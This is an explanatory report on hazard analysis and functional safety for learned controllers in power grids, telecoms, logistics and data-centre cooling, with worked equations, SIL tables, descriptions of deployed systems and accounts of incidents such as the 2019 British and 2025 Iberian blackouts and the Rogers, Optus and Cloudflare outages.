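# Hazard analysis for learned controllers in grids, telecoms and logistics

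## What are learned controllers, hazard analysis and functional safety?

A controller is a device or program that measures a process and issues commands to keep it within bounds. Electricity grids, telecoms networks and logistics systems depend on large numbers of controllers, and for most of their history engineers wrote the rules these controllers follow. A learned controller gets some or all of its mapping from measurements to commands through training, on data or in simulation. Engineers can't check the learned part line by line because no one wrote it.

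Two established safety disciplines apply to such a controller. Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause a loss, ideally before anyone builds it. The most relevant method here is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective and control systems working correctly. Its main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998.

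### A voltage controller on a local feeder

A feeder is the line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses, and its voltage has to stay near a nominal value. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) uses a normal range of 230 volts plus or minus 10% (207 to 253 volts). *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) gives plus or minus 5% as typical. Rooftop solar makes this harder, because panels push power back up the line on sunny days and raise the voltage.

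The inverter, the electronics that connect the panels to the line, can push the voltage back. It does so with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between source and load without doing net work. For a stretch of line from point i to point j, and leaving out a small loss term, the standard relation is

V_j² ≈ V_i² − 2(R·p + X·q)

Here R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and p and q are the active and reactive power flowing towards j. An inverter at j can raise the voltage there by injecting reactive power, which reduces q, or lower it by absorbing reactive power, which increases q.

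The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a general control loop that fits this arrangement well. The controlled process is the feeder with its loads and panels. The controller is the program that picks the inverter's reactive-power set-point, which is the command. The voltage reading is the feedback. The controller contains a control algorithm, which turns information into a command, and a process model, which is the set of assumptions about the process that the algorithm uses. For a simple voltage controller, the process model may be just the assumption that the latest reading is the present voltage.

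That assumption can fail. Smith and colleagues analyse a case in which the reading arrives late, so the inverter applies a set-point suited to a voltage that has already changed, and the voltage may start to oscillate. They could not tell from the analysis how bad this would be, so they specified tests with delays such as 100 milliseconds and one second. Leveson and Thomas give a more drastic example of a wrong process model, the Mars Polar Lander. Noise from the sensors on its landing legs registered as a touchdown, and the software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The noise was normal for those sensors, but nobody had included it in the software requirements.

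### From a written rule to a trained network

An inverter usually follows a droop curve, a set of straight-line segments that give reactive power as a function of local voltage. In a band around the nominal voltage, the inverter neither absorbs nor injects reactive power. Above that band it absorbs reactive power in proportion to the excess voltage, up to its rating, and below the band it injects reactive power. A few numbers define the whole curve, so an engineer can calculate the response to 251 volts, for example, by hand.

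The rule responds to one local value and ignores the rest of the feeder. An optimiser could find better set-points for all the inverters together, but it needs an accurate network model and current load and generation data, which utilities often lack. Training a controller can provide some of the optimiser's performance without running the optimiser live.

In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers. Engineers run the optimiser offline on many combinations of load and generation, record its solutions, and adjust a neural network's parameters until the network's outputs match them. *Learning Local Volt/Var Controllers Towards Efficient Network Operation with Stability Guarantees* (2022) does this with one network per device, each taking only the local voltage as input. *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) restricts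 the networks' form so that the feedback loop provably settles.

Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* that several different sets of set-points can be equally good, so a network trained to predict the optimiser's final answer for the whole feeder has no single answer to learn. Direct prediction also does not guarantee that the voltages stay within limits. Their own network imitates one step of the optimiser's calculation, which has a unique answer, and they prove a bound on how far the result can exceed the limits. They tested it in simulation on a 93-node system.

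Reinforcement learning has no answer key. A program tries commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a score. In Akter and Nazaripouya's version the program observes the voltages, the capacitor switches and the state of the batteries. It then sets the capacitors and batteries, and loses points for wasted power and for wear on equipment. Training looks for the policy (the mapping from observations to commands) with the highest expected total reward, subject to a limit on voltage violations:

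maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward at step t, c_t the cost of any voltage violation, d the allowance, and γ a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. The limit applies to an expected total. A policy can satisfy it and still push the voltage out of range at particular moments, which is a weaker promise than a safety engineer would normally want. Trial and error also means trying bad commands. Akter and Nazaripouya therefore preview each command in a power-flow simulation during training and correct it if a voltage would leave its limits. Their results too come from simulation, on a 13-node test feeder.

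A system may also have more than one learner. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a task with twelve devices on one network, four of them solar inverters. Each device bases its actions on its own voltage, its neighbours' voltages and a short summary of the system, and all twelve share one reward.

Other parts of the control loop can also be learned. In *NEO-Grid* (2025), a neural network models the physical feeder in a voltage optimisation, so the process model is learned but an explicit calculation still produces the command. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) combines a language model with a reinforcement-learning policy that trains in simulation and then sets the inverters' reactive power during the day.

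Whether the parameters stay fixed after installation matters for all of these designs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that systems that keep learning in use can depart from their original specification and are difficult to validate.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

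A common objection to learned controllers is that they are non-deterministic. People mean at least four things by this, and the remedies differ.

Some controllers choose their commands partly at random. Akter and Nazaripouya's method trains a controller to output a probability distribution over commands, so the same voltages can lead to different commands. The randomness helps the program explore during training. In service, an engineer can usually remove it by always using the distribution's mean.

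Repeated runs can also give slightly different numbers because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In ordinary double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. Graphics processors add many partial sums in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and the workload. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on a single device typically agree exactly, but runs on different chip designs may not. *DiFR* (2025) cites work showing that suitable routines remove much of the variation once the model, software and device are fixed.

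Whether such differences matter depends on the command. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that they rarely change a language model's output but can flip a choice between two nearly equal options, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that outputs can then diverge significantly even with random sampling off. By the same logic, a change in the last digit of a reactive-power set-point is harmless, but a change that small could switch a capacitor on or off if the network's output is right at the threshold. Most of this evidence concerns language models on shared servers, where the workload changes constantly. A small network on a dedicated chip should be much less affected.

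Retraining is more serious because test results for last year's controller do not automatically hold for this year's, even if the feeder and the training method are the same. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting parameters can produce a vastly different final model. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also cautions that training data added to deal with one risk can disturb the behaviour that dealt with another.

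The last meaning applies to a perfectly repeatable controller. If an engineer fixes the parameters, turns off random sampling and never changes the chip, the same readings will always produce the same command, but nobody may be able to predict the command for untried readings. One controller in Pan and colleagues' test problems takes 195 inputs, and even ten levels per input would make 10¹⁹⁵ combinations. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the same effect, in which a deterministic model's outputs look probabilistic. No setting removes this unpredictability, which is probably the biggest obstacle to arguing that a learned controller is safe.

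### Hazards, losses and safety functions

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as something unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as injury, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. For the feeder, Smith and colleagues list over-voltage and voltage oscillation, which can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, and under-voltage, which can interrupt supply. Under this definition, a faulty voltage sensor may cause a hazard but is not one itself. Bad weather is not a hazard either, because it is part of the environment and the designers cannot control it.

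IEC 61508 defines a hazard more narrowly than STPA does, as a potential source of harm, where harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A power cut that hurts nobody and breaks nothing is a loss in STPA but not harm under IEC 61508. STPA's wider definition seems to suit infrastructure better, because interrupted service is often the main damage.

A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. On the feeder, it could be a relay that disconnects the inverter when the voltage passes a limit. The safe state is then "inverter disconnected", which is safe only with respect to over-voltage. If many inverters disconnect at once while the feeder depends on their output, under-voltage may follow.

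The relay is separate from the controller that regulates the voltage from minute to minute. If the relay can do its job regardless of what the controller does, the controller's errors mostly reduce efficiency. Lundteigen (2026), a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains in *Functional Safety* that when safety depends on the controller always regulating correctly, the control function itself falls within the scope of functional safety. Lundteigen names machinery and railway signalling as fields where this is common.

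Either part can fail in two ways. A random hardware failure is a component wearing out or breaking at an unpredictable time. Engineers can use field data to estimate how often this happens, and they can install a spare. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, the design or the way people use the system. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions do, and only a change to the design or procedures removes it. A bad command from a trained network with fixed parameters is a systematic failure. A spare does not help, because a second inverter running the same network would issue the same bad command given the same readings.

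### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliably a safety function must work, with SIL 4 the strictest. The measure of reliability depends on how often the function has to act. In low-demand operation, where the function is needed less than once a year on average, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. In high-demand or continuous operation, it is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the bands for each SIL as Lundteigen sets them out, with the upper limit of each hourly band converted into years.

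| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly limit as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |

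Suppose the relay has a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, so it fails on average once in 200 demands. If an over-voltage occurs about once a year, the relay should miss one about every 200 years. If safety instead depends on a voltage controller at every moment, the controller has to meet an hourly failure target. Even SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

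A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a particular safety function, not to a whole device. Lundteigen notes that the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, so the SIL also sets how strict the design and software work must be. These requirements matter for a trained network because its errors are systematic, and a failure rate for worn-out parts does not capture them.

A utility that wants a trained neural network to regulate the voltage on its feeder needs to know whether its engineers can find the hazards, including those that arise when every component works as designed. It also needs to know whether they can show that the controller is safe enough when no one wrote down the rule it follows.

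## What do learned controllers do in infrastructure today?

As of late 2026, the learned programs that grid operators describe publicly mostly forecast and advise. Learned control of physical equipment has a longer public record in data-centre cooling, where Google, Meta and others have reported results from live systems since 2018. Reinforcement learning for grid voltage control is still mostly tested in simulation, although a prototype has run in a provincial control centre in China.

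Learned controllers differ in how much authority they have. Some only give advice, and a person decides whether to act on it. Others choose set-points (target values, such as a water temperature) within fixed limits, and conventional controllers adjust the equipment to reach them. Others command the equipment directly, for example by setting the speed of a fan or the position of a valve.

A controller that only recommends actions can be more dangerous than one that applies set-points itself within fixed bounds. A tired operator who accepts every recommendation provides little protection, while a bounded set-point is harmless if every value in the permitted range is safe.

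### Power grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned tools already in use, which forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers up to a week ahead. A third tool, still in development in August 2025, looks for errors in market prices. ERCOT had traced most price anomalies to wrong input data in its dispatch software, and its existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

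None of these tools sends commands, but an operator or dispatch program that relies on a bad forecast can still issue a bad command. A hazard analysis therefore has to include forecasts too.

ERCOT's list of possible uses goes much further, including reinforcement learning for frequency and voltage control, and language models that recommend emergency measures such as load shedding (cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid). ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to incomplete and scattered data, a staff hired for power-systems experience, security standards that limit the use of cloud computing, and the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

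The international picture is similar, if older. For CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of this association of power-system engineers surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. Of these, 58 were system operators. The group then chose five uses to study in detail, based on their maturity and the sector's interest:

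- forecasting renewable output
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance
- sorting alarms and helping with reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- managing congestion on overloaded lines

Congestion management is the closest to control, because relieving a line means changing what generators or switches do. The others mainly give people information.

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts and concludes that grid operators need to change their research and development environments before they can adopt AI faster without lowering the quality of testing. Antoine Marot of the French operator RTE worked on both surveys, so they may not be independent evidence. PJM (2024), which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, is cautious after its own experiments and does not expect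 the technology to reach its potential quickly.

There is less evidence for learned control of the grid itself. Grid Mind is a reinforcement-learning program that picks voltage set-points for generators. Diao, Wang and colleagues tested it on tens of thousands of scenarios in a simulated network with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet) and reported promising performance in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

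*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined that experiment and found it rather easy. Load changes in the 14-bus network never produced low voltages, even at 120% of normal load. The trained program had learned just two combinations of set-points, which worked in every scenario and which an engineer could have specified by hand. The result gives little reason to expect good performance on a harder network.

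A later system came closer to operation. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. Every five minutes it interacts with the centre's energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and run the grid. The prototype takes less than 20 milliseconds to calculate how to regulate voltages and reduce losses without overloading lines.

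The evidence for the Jiangsu prototype comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which are a better test than an artificial network. But a program can exchange data with a live control room without moving any equipment, so the prototype is best classed as a trial on live data. It has not been shown to control equipment directly.

In all these cases, conventional relays still disconnect faulty equipment regardless of any forecast or recommendation. Relays may eventually use learning too. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the relaying committee of the IEEE's power engineering society (PES PSRC), lists neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults as an emerging application. In such a fault, such as a fallen line on dry ground, the current may be too small to trip an ordinary relay. A network used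 this way would be part of the safety function, so its mistakes would matter more than those of a forecasting tool.

### Telecoms and logistics

Learned programs can be used at each grade of authority in radio networks and warehouses. The examples here show where such programs can fit, but not how many companies use them.

In a mobile network, a program could adjust the downward tilt of antennas or switch off lightly used radio equipment at night to save energy. Both tasks suit bounded set-points, because the operator can fix the permitted angles and keep a basic layer of cells switched on regardless of what the program recommends. A program that assigns radio capacity from moment to moment leaves less time for outside checks. In either case, the main loss is interrupted service, which can include emergency calls.

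In a warehouse, fleet software assigns jobs and routes to robots. If each robot has a separate safety-rated scanner that stops it when a person steps into its path, a bad route mostly causes delays. Limit switches and interlocks can protect port cranes in a similar way by physically or electrically blocking certain movements. Driverless freight is harder to protect this way. If a lorry relies on a learned program to recognise obstacles, a simple scanner may not detect them far enough ahead at motorway speed to serve as a backup, and stopping in a traffic lane can create a new hazard.

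### Google's cooling system

Data centres show how a company can move from advice to automatic control of physical equipment, in this case the cooling plant. Servers that overheat can shut down and interrupt the services they run.

In 2016, Google used neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres and reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which adjusted the cooling itself instead of waiting for operators to do it.

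Every five minutes, this system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use, and from the combinations that met the safety constraints, the program picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It then sent its choice from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao call this direct control, but the local check makes it closer to bounded set-points.

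The conventional rules stayed in place as a fallback. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system switched to a neutral state automatically if it broke a safety constraint. The handover was gradual to avoid sudden changes to the plant. The program discarded settings whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and Google gave up some energy savings to keep it within a narrow operating range.

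Sources disagree on whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source that shows more than predictive control. A later paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the algorithm as reinforcement learning. For safety, the label matters less than which part of the controller is learned. Here, as in NEO-Grid, the process model is learned and an explicit search picks the command.

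### Inside a learned chiller controller

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives much more detail. It reports live experiments with the building-systems company Trane on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the program controlled the chiller plant, which produces cold water for the air conditioning.

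Every five minutes the program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings. All of them respect fixed limits, such as a chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). Ten neural networks then predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measurements that have to stay in bounds. The program keeps a combination a only if

μ(a) + α·σ(a) ≤ u

for each measurement with an upper limit u. Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how much the ten predictions disagree, and α sets the size of the safety margin (1 in these experiments). Disagreement is a sign that the networks have little relevant data, so the program stays further from the limit when it is unsure. From what remains, it usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for disagreement.

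The program can guarantee that it never requests a water temperature outside the permitted range, but it cannot guarantee that the plant's future measurements will stay in bounds, because that depends on the predictions being right.

About 5% of the time, the program randomly tried a less certain combination in order to learn, and it kept doing this in service. The team also retrained the networks every day, so a controller tested one day differed slightly from the one running the next.

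In an early version, the networks learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant, and their predictions often did not depend on the proposed settings at all. This happened because the training data came from Trane's rule-based controller, which rarely varied many of the settings. The networks' average error still looked good, but they could not predict that a proposed setting would break a limit if their predictions did not depend on it. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They fixed it by choosing the inputs more carefully and, for some relationships, by training only on data from the program's own decisions.

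The program also saved energy by learning to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. A thermometer inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, so a set-point of 47°F gave water at 45°F, the limit. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same set-point would give water at 47°F, above the limit, until the program adapted. Routine maintenance could therefore turn a good command into a bad one without any component failing.

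Much of the protection was conventional. The building management system checked the program's commands and could change them. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The plant went back to rule-based control if the program broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable settings. A person then had to flip a switch before the program could take over again.

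### Other live cooling systems

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned policy that sets only one value, the amount of air that the fans supply. The policy has run at a pilot site since 2021, while the building management system has kept its separate control loops for temperature and humidity. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator so that training could include conditions that do not appear in the site's records. By 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

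A Chinese data centre gave a learned policy more direct control of its cooling. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the policy on historical records without a simulator. It used around 80 inputs to set the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit, up to 22 values in a room with 11 units. The training reward imposed only a soft temperature limit, by penalising high temperatures. As a more practical safeguard, the operator at first let the policy control only 4 of the 11 units. After good early results, the operator allowed 6 and then all 11.

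Amazon has the largest installation in this group by number of machines, but its program only gives advice. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes its use with more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units at over 200 sites. Every hour the program recommends two limits that determine when a unit draws in outdoor air, and building operators enter them by hand.

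The work is not yet fully automated, partly because operators do not yet trust the algorithm. Access to the command system would also create a security risk by exposing more critical set-points that could disable a unit completely. Cui and colleagues expect to automate more of the work once they solve the security problem. All units at a site share one policy, so with more automation an error in that policy could affect every unit there at once.

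Companies are still starting new trials of learned controllers. According to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a proof of concept in July 2026 for a system that predicts the servers' thermal state and adjusts the cooling to match. They want to turn it into a commercial product.

### Reported savings and safety records

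All the figures in the table come from the companies or research teams that built the systems, and they measure different things.

| System | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gamble and Gao) | about 30% less energy per unit of cooling | the sites' own history |
| Two commercial sites (Luo and colleagues) | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | rule-based control on alternate days |
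| Meta pilot | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | the original way of setting airflow |
| Chinese data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | 14–21% of air-unit energy, relative to server energy | conventional control at similar server loads |
| Amazon (Cui and colleagues) | 5% of average power, calculated for one unit | industry-standard settings |

Google's energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, but they were measured against a historical baseline, so other changes at the sites could explain part of the increase. The Trane experiments are the most convincing. The team alternated controllers from day to day, left out the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. They had also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The learned controller saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably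 because the equipment was already close to capacity. A mistake would also be hardest to recover from in those conditions.

The Chinese savings are large percentages of a small amount of energy. Under conventional control, the air units in one server room used 4.42% as much energy as the servers. In the first test of the learned policy they used 3.62%, so the saving was less than 1% of the servers' consumption. The measure also leaves out the chilled-water plant, and the policy tended to open the water valves slightly wider. Amazon's 5% comes from a calculation on historical data, and the company withheld its live results. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey published in September, finds that evidence from deployment has fallen behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

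The safety records are encouraging but short. Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification in its pilot. The program in the Trane experiments broke its limits about as often as the rule-based controller did, sometimes because the limits were too tight for either to meet. Zhan and colleagues saw no temperature violations in just over 2,000 hours. The SIL 1 limit for continuous operation refers to 100,000 hours, about fifty times the length of that trial.

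## What do documented control-system incidents show?

Four of six well-documented control failures between 2019 and 2026 involved only conventional controllers, as far as the investigators describe them. These were power cuts in Britain and on the Iberian Peninsula and telecoms outages in Canada and Australia. The other two involved software with learned parts. They were an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, and a run of mistakes by Waymo's driverless taxis. None of the six had a learned controller in charge of grid equipment, telecoms routing or a warehouse.

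In the incidents involving conventional controllers, much of the equipment operated as configured, and the losses came from wrong assumptions about the rest of the system. These incidents still help in judging learned controllers because training does not remove such assumptions.

### Power cuts in Britain and Iberia

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are routine, and the line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. But within two minutes, about 1.15 million customers had lost power because controllers elsewhere on the grid reacted badly to the disturbance.

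The largest single loss was at Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator, the farm's onshore control system worked as expected, but the turbine controllers responded incorrectly to voltage fluctuations on the farm's offshore network. The two sets of controllers became unstable together, and output fell from 799 to 62 megawatts (MW). In a statement reproduced in Watt-Logic's *9 August blackout* (2019), Ørsted, which ran the farm, blamed an "insufficiently damped electrical resonance", meaning an electrical oscillation that the system did not suppress quickly enough.

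There had been a warning ten minutes earlier, when the same instability appeared without any loss of output. Simulations had also suggested that the voltage control would perform poorly at the farm's full planned capacity of 1,200 MW, though none had predicted trouble at 799 MW. Ørsted had scheduled a software update for 13 August but brought it forward to 10 August, the day after the power cut.

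At almost the same moment, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station shut down because the readings from its three speed sensors differed by more than the control system allowed. Some small generators had disconnected straight after the lightning, and in total the grid lost more than 1,130 MW in about a second.

Many small generators then made the shortage worse. They have relays that disconnect them if they become cut off from the main grid, because a generator that keeps feeding an isolated patch of network can be dangerous. Some of these relays can't detect isolation directly. They infer it from how fast the frequency changes, and some older ones trip at 0.125 hertz (Hz) per second. But a sudden shortage of power on an intact grid also changes the frequency, at a rate of roughly

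f₀·ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery. A loss of 1,130 MW therefore crosses the old threshold whenever E is below about 226,000 megawatt-seconds. Wind farms and solar panels add little to E, so the threshold became easier to cross as they replaced older power stations. On 9 August, an estimated 350 to 430 MW of small generators disconnected unnecessarily.

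The system operator had backup power for a loss of 1,000 MW, but losses had now reached about 1,500 MW. The frequency began to recover, then a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down. When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, automatic relays cut off 892 MW of demand. This last safeguard worked, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes. But load on the main grid fell by only about 350 MW, which suggests that roughly 550 MW of local generation was lost at the same time. Ofgem could not fully explain this, though it found that some local networks had cut off generators that were supplying emergency reserve.

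The railways had the worst disruption. Trains of two classes had protection that shut them down when the supply frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and Ofgem counts 29 that stopped this way. A technician had to reset 22 of them, and operators cancelled 371 services. National Grid ESO, the system operator, had put the number of trains that shut down at about 60 in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

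The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was more severe and had a different mechanism, excessive voltage. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel of 49 experts found several causes, and an important one was how solar and wind plants handled reactive power.

Many of these plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power Q in a constant ratio to their active power P:

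Q = P·tan φ

with φ constant. Voltage does not appear in this rule. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs about 100 megavars of reactive power, and if its output drops to 250 MW it absorbs only about 50. The voltage then rises, whether or not it was already too high. An inverter on a droop curve would have absorbed more as the voltage went up.

Other sources of voltage control were also weak. Conventional power stations had to stay close to a reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, but the rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and some did not comply. Staff had to switch shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

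Generators started to disconnect at 12:32:57, taking 355 MW offline in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and then 928 MW across five provinces. Each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The relays protected individual plants from high voltage but harmed the grid, and many had settings that did not match the requirements. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers, operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It helps when there is too little power, but it can worsen high voltage because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

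The blackout cut off 25,638 MW of load in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, the whole load of both countries, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The panel's analysis of causes includes no learned component. Its recommendations include moving from fixed power factors to active voltage control, according to pv magazine. That change would give utilities many more places where they could install learned controllers.

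### Telecoms outages at Rogers and Optus

Routers, the devices that forward data through a network, constantly exchange information about which destinations they can reach. A router has limited memory and processing power, so too much of this information can overwhelm it, as happened at the Canadian operator Rogers on 8 July 2022.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' review published by Canada's telecoms regulator, describes how staff deleted a filter while tidying some routers' configuration. The filter had kept most of the internet's routing information out of the network's core. The core routers began to fail within two minutes because they had no limit on how much routing information they would accept. Mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost both, and the outage lasted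 26 hours.

Preset limits on routers caused the Australian operator Optus's outage on 8 November 2023. During a software upgrade at its parent company's internet exchange, routing information reached Optus by a different path and exceeded a limit. About 90 routers disconnected themselves from the core to avoid an overload. According to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the chief executive told senators that the technical team had not known about this failsafe. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* quotes the company's explanation that the limits were defaults. Around 10.2 million subscribers lost service, and staff had to restart about 100 devices at 14 sites.

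Two national networks went down, one because it lacked a limit and the other because of a limit that worked as configured. Disconnecting an overloaded router is sensible if the others can take over its traffic, but if every router has the same setting and receives the same data, they can all disconnect at once and take the network down. Spare routers don't help in that case, for the same reason that a second inverter with the same trained network wouldn't.

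Both outages also blocked emergency calls because customers' phones treated a transmitting mast as a working network. A phone can use another operator's network for an emergency call if its own has disappeared. But radio masts kept transmitting after the core network had failed, so many phones stayed connected to masts that could not carry a call. At Optus, the 4G and 5G masts shut down automatically as intended, but parts of the older 3G network stayed on.

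Optus first reported 229 failed emergency calls and later corrected this to at least 2,697. The regulator, ACMA, counted people instead of calls. *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (ACMA, 2024) reports that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number and that Optus failed to carry out 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call. In July 2026, ACMA took Optus to court over another outage, in September 2025, during which some emergency calls again failed to connect (ACMA, 2026).

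The Rogers case also involved an automated risk assessment. The company deleted the filter in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that it had initially rated as high-risk. An algorithm that took earlier successes into account lowered the rating of this phase to "Low", so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior managers. The success of the first five phases was weak evidence that deleting a filter in the sixth would be safe.

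Xona Partners does not describe this algorithm as machine learning, but people could easily make the same mistake in reasoning about a learned controller that has run for a year without trouble. That record is good evidence only for conditions like those in that year.

Recovery was slow because Rogers relied on the failed network to repair it. Engineers could not reach the routers remotely, and most had Rogers phones. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. A learned controller that sends its commands from the cloud, as Google's cooling program did, also depends on a network, so it needs a local fallback.

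### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare uses a learned model to score how likely it is that a request to a website comes from a bot. Website owners can use the score to decide which requests to block. The model reads a list of features, the traits of a request that it uses to make its prediction, from a file. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

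On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file that lists the input features for one of Cloudflare's machine-learning models. The model normally used about 60 features, and the surrounding software had room for 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, which the software that routes traffic treated as a fatal error, so visitors to many websites got an error page.

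Some customers were still using an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. This failure was less obvious than an error page. Websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors, because a rule that blocks every low score treats a zero as a sign of a bot unless its author has made an exception.

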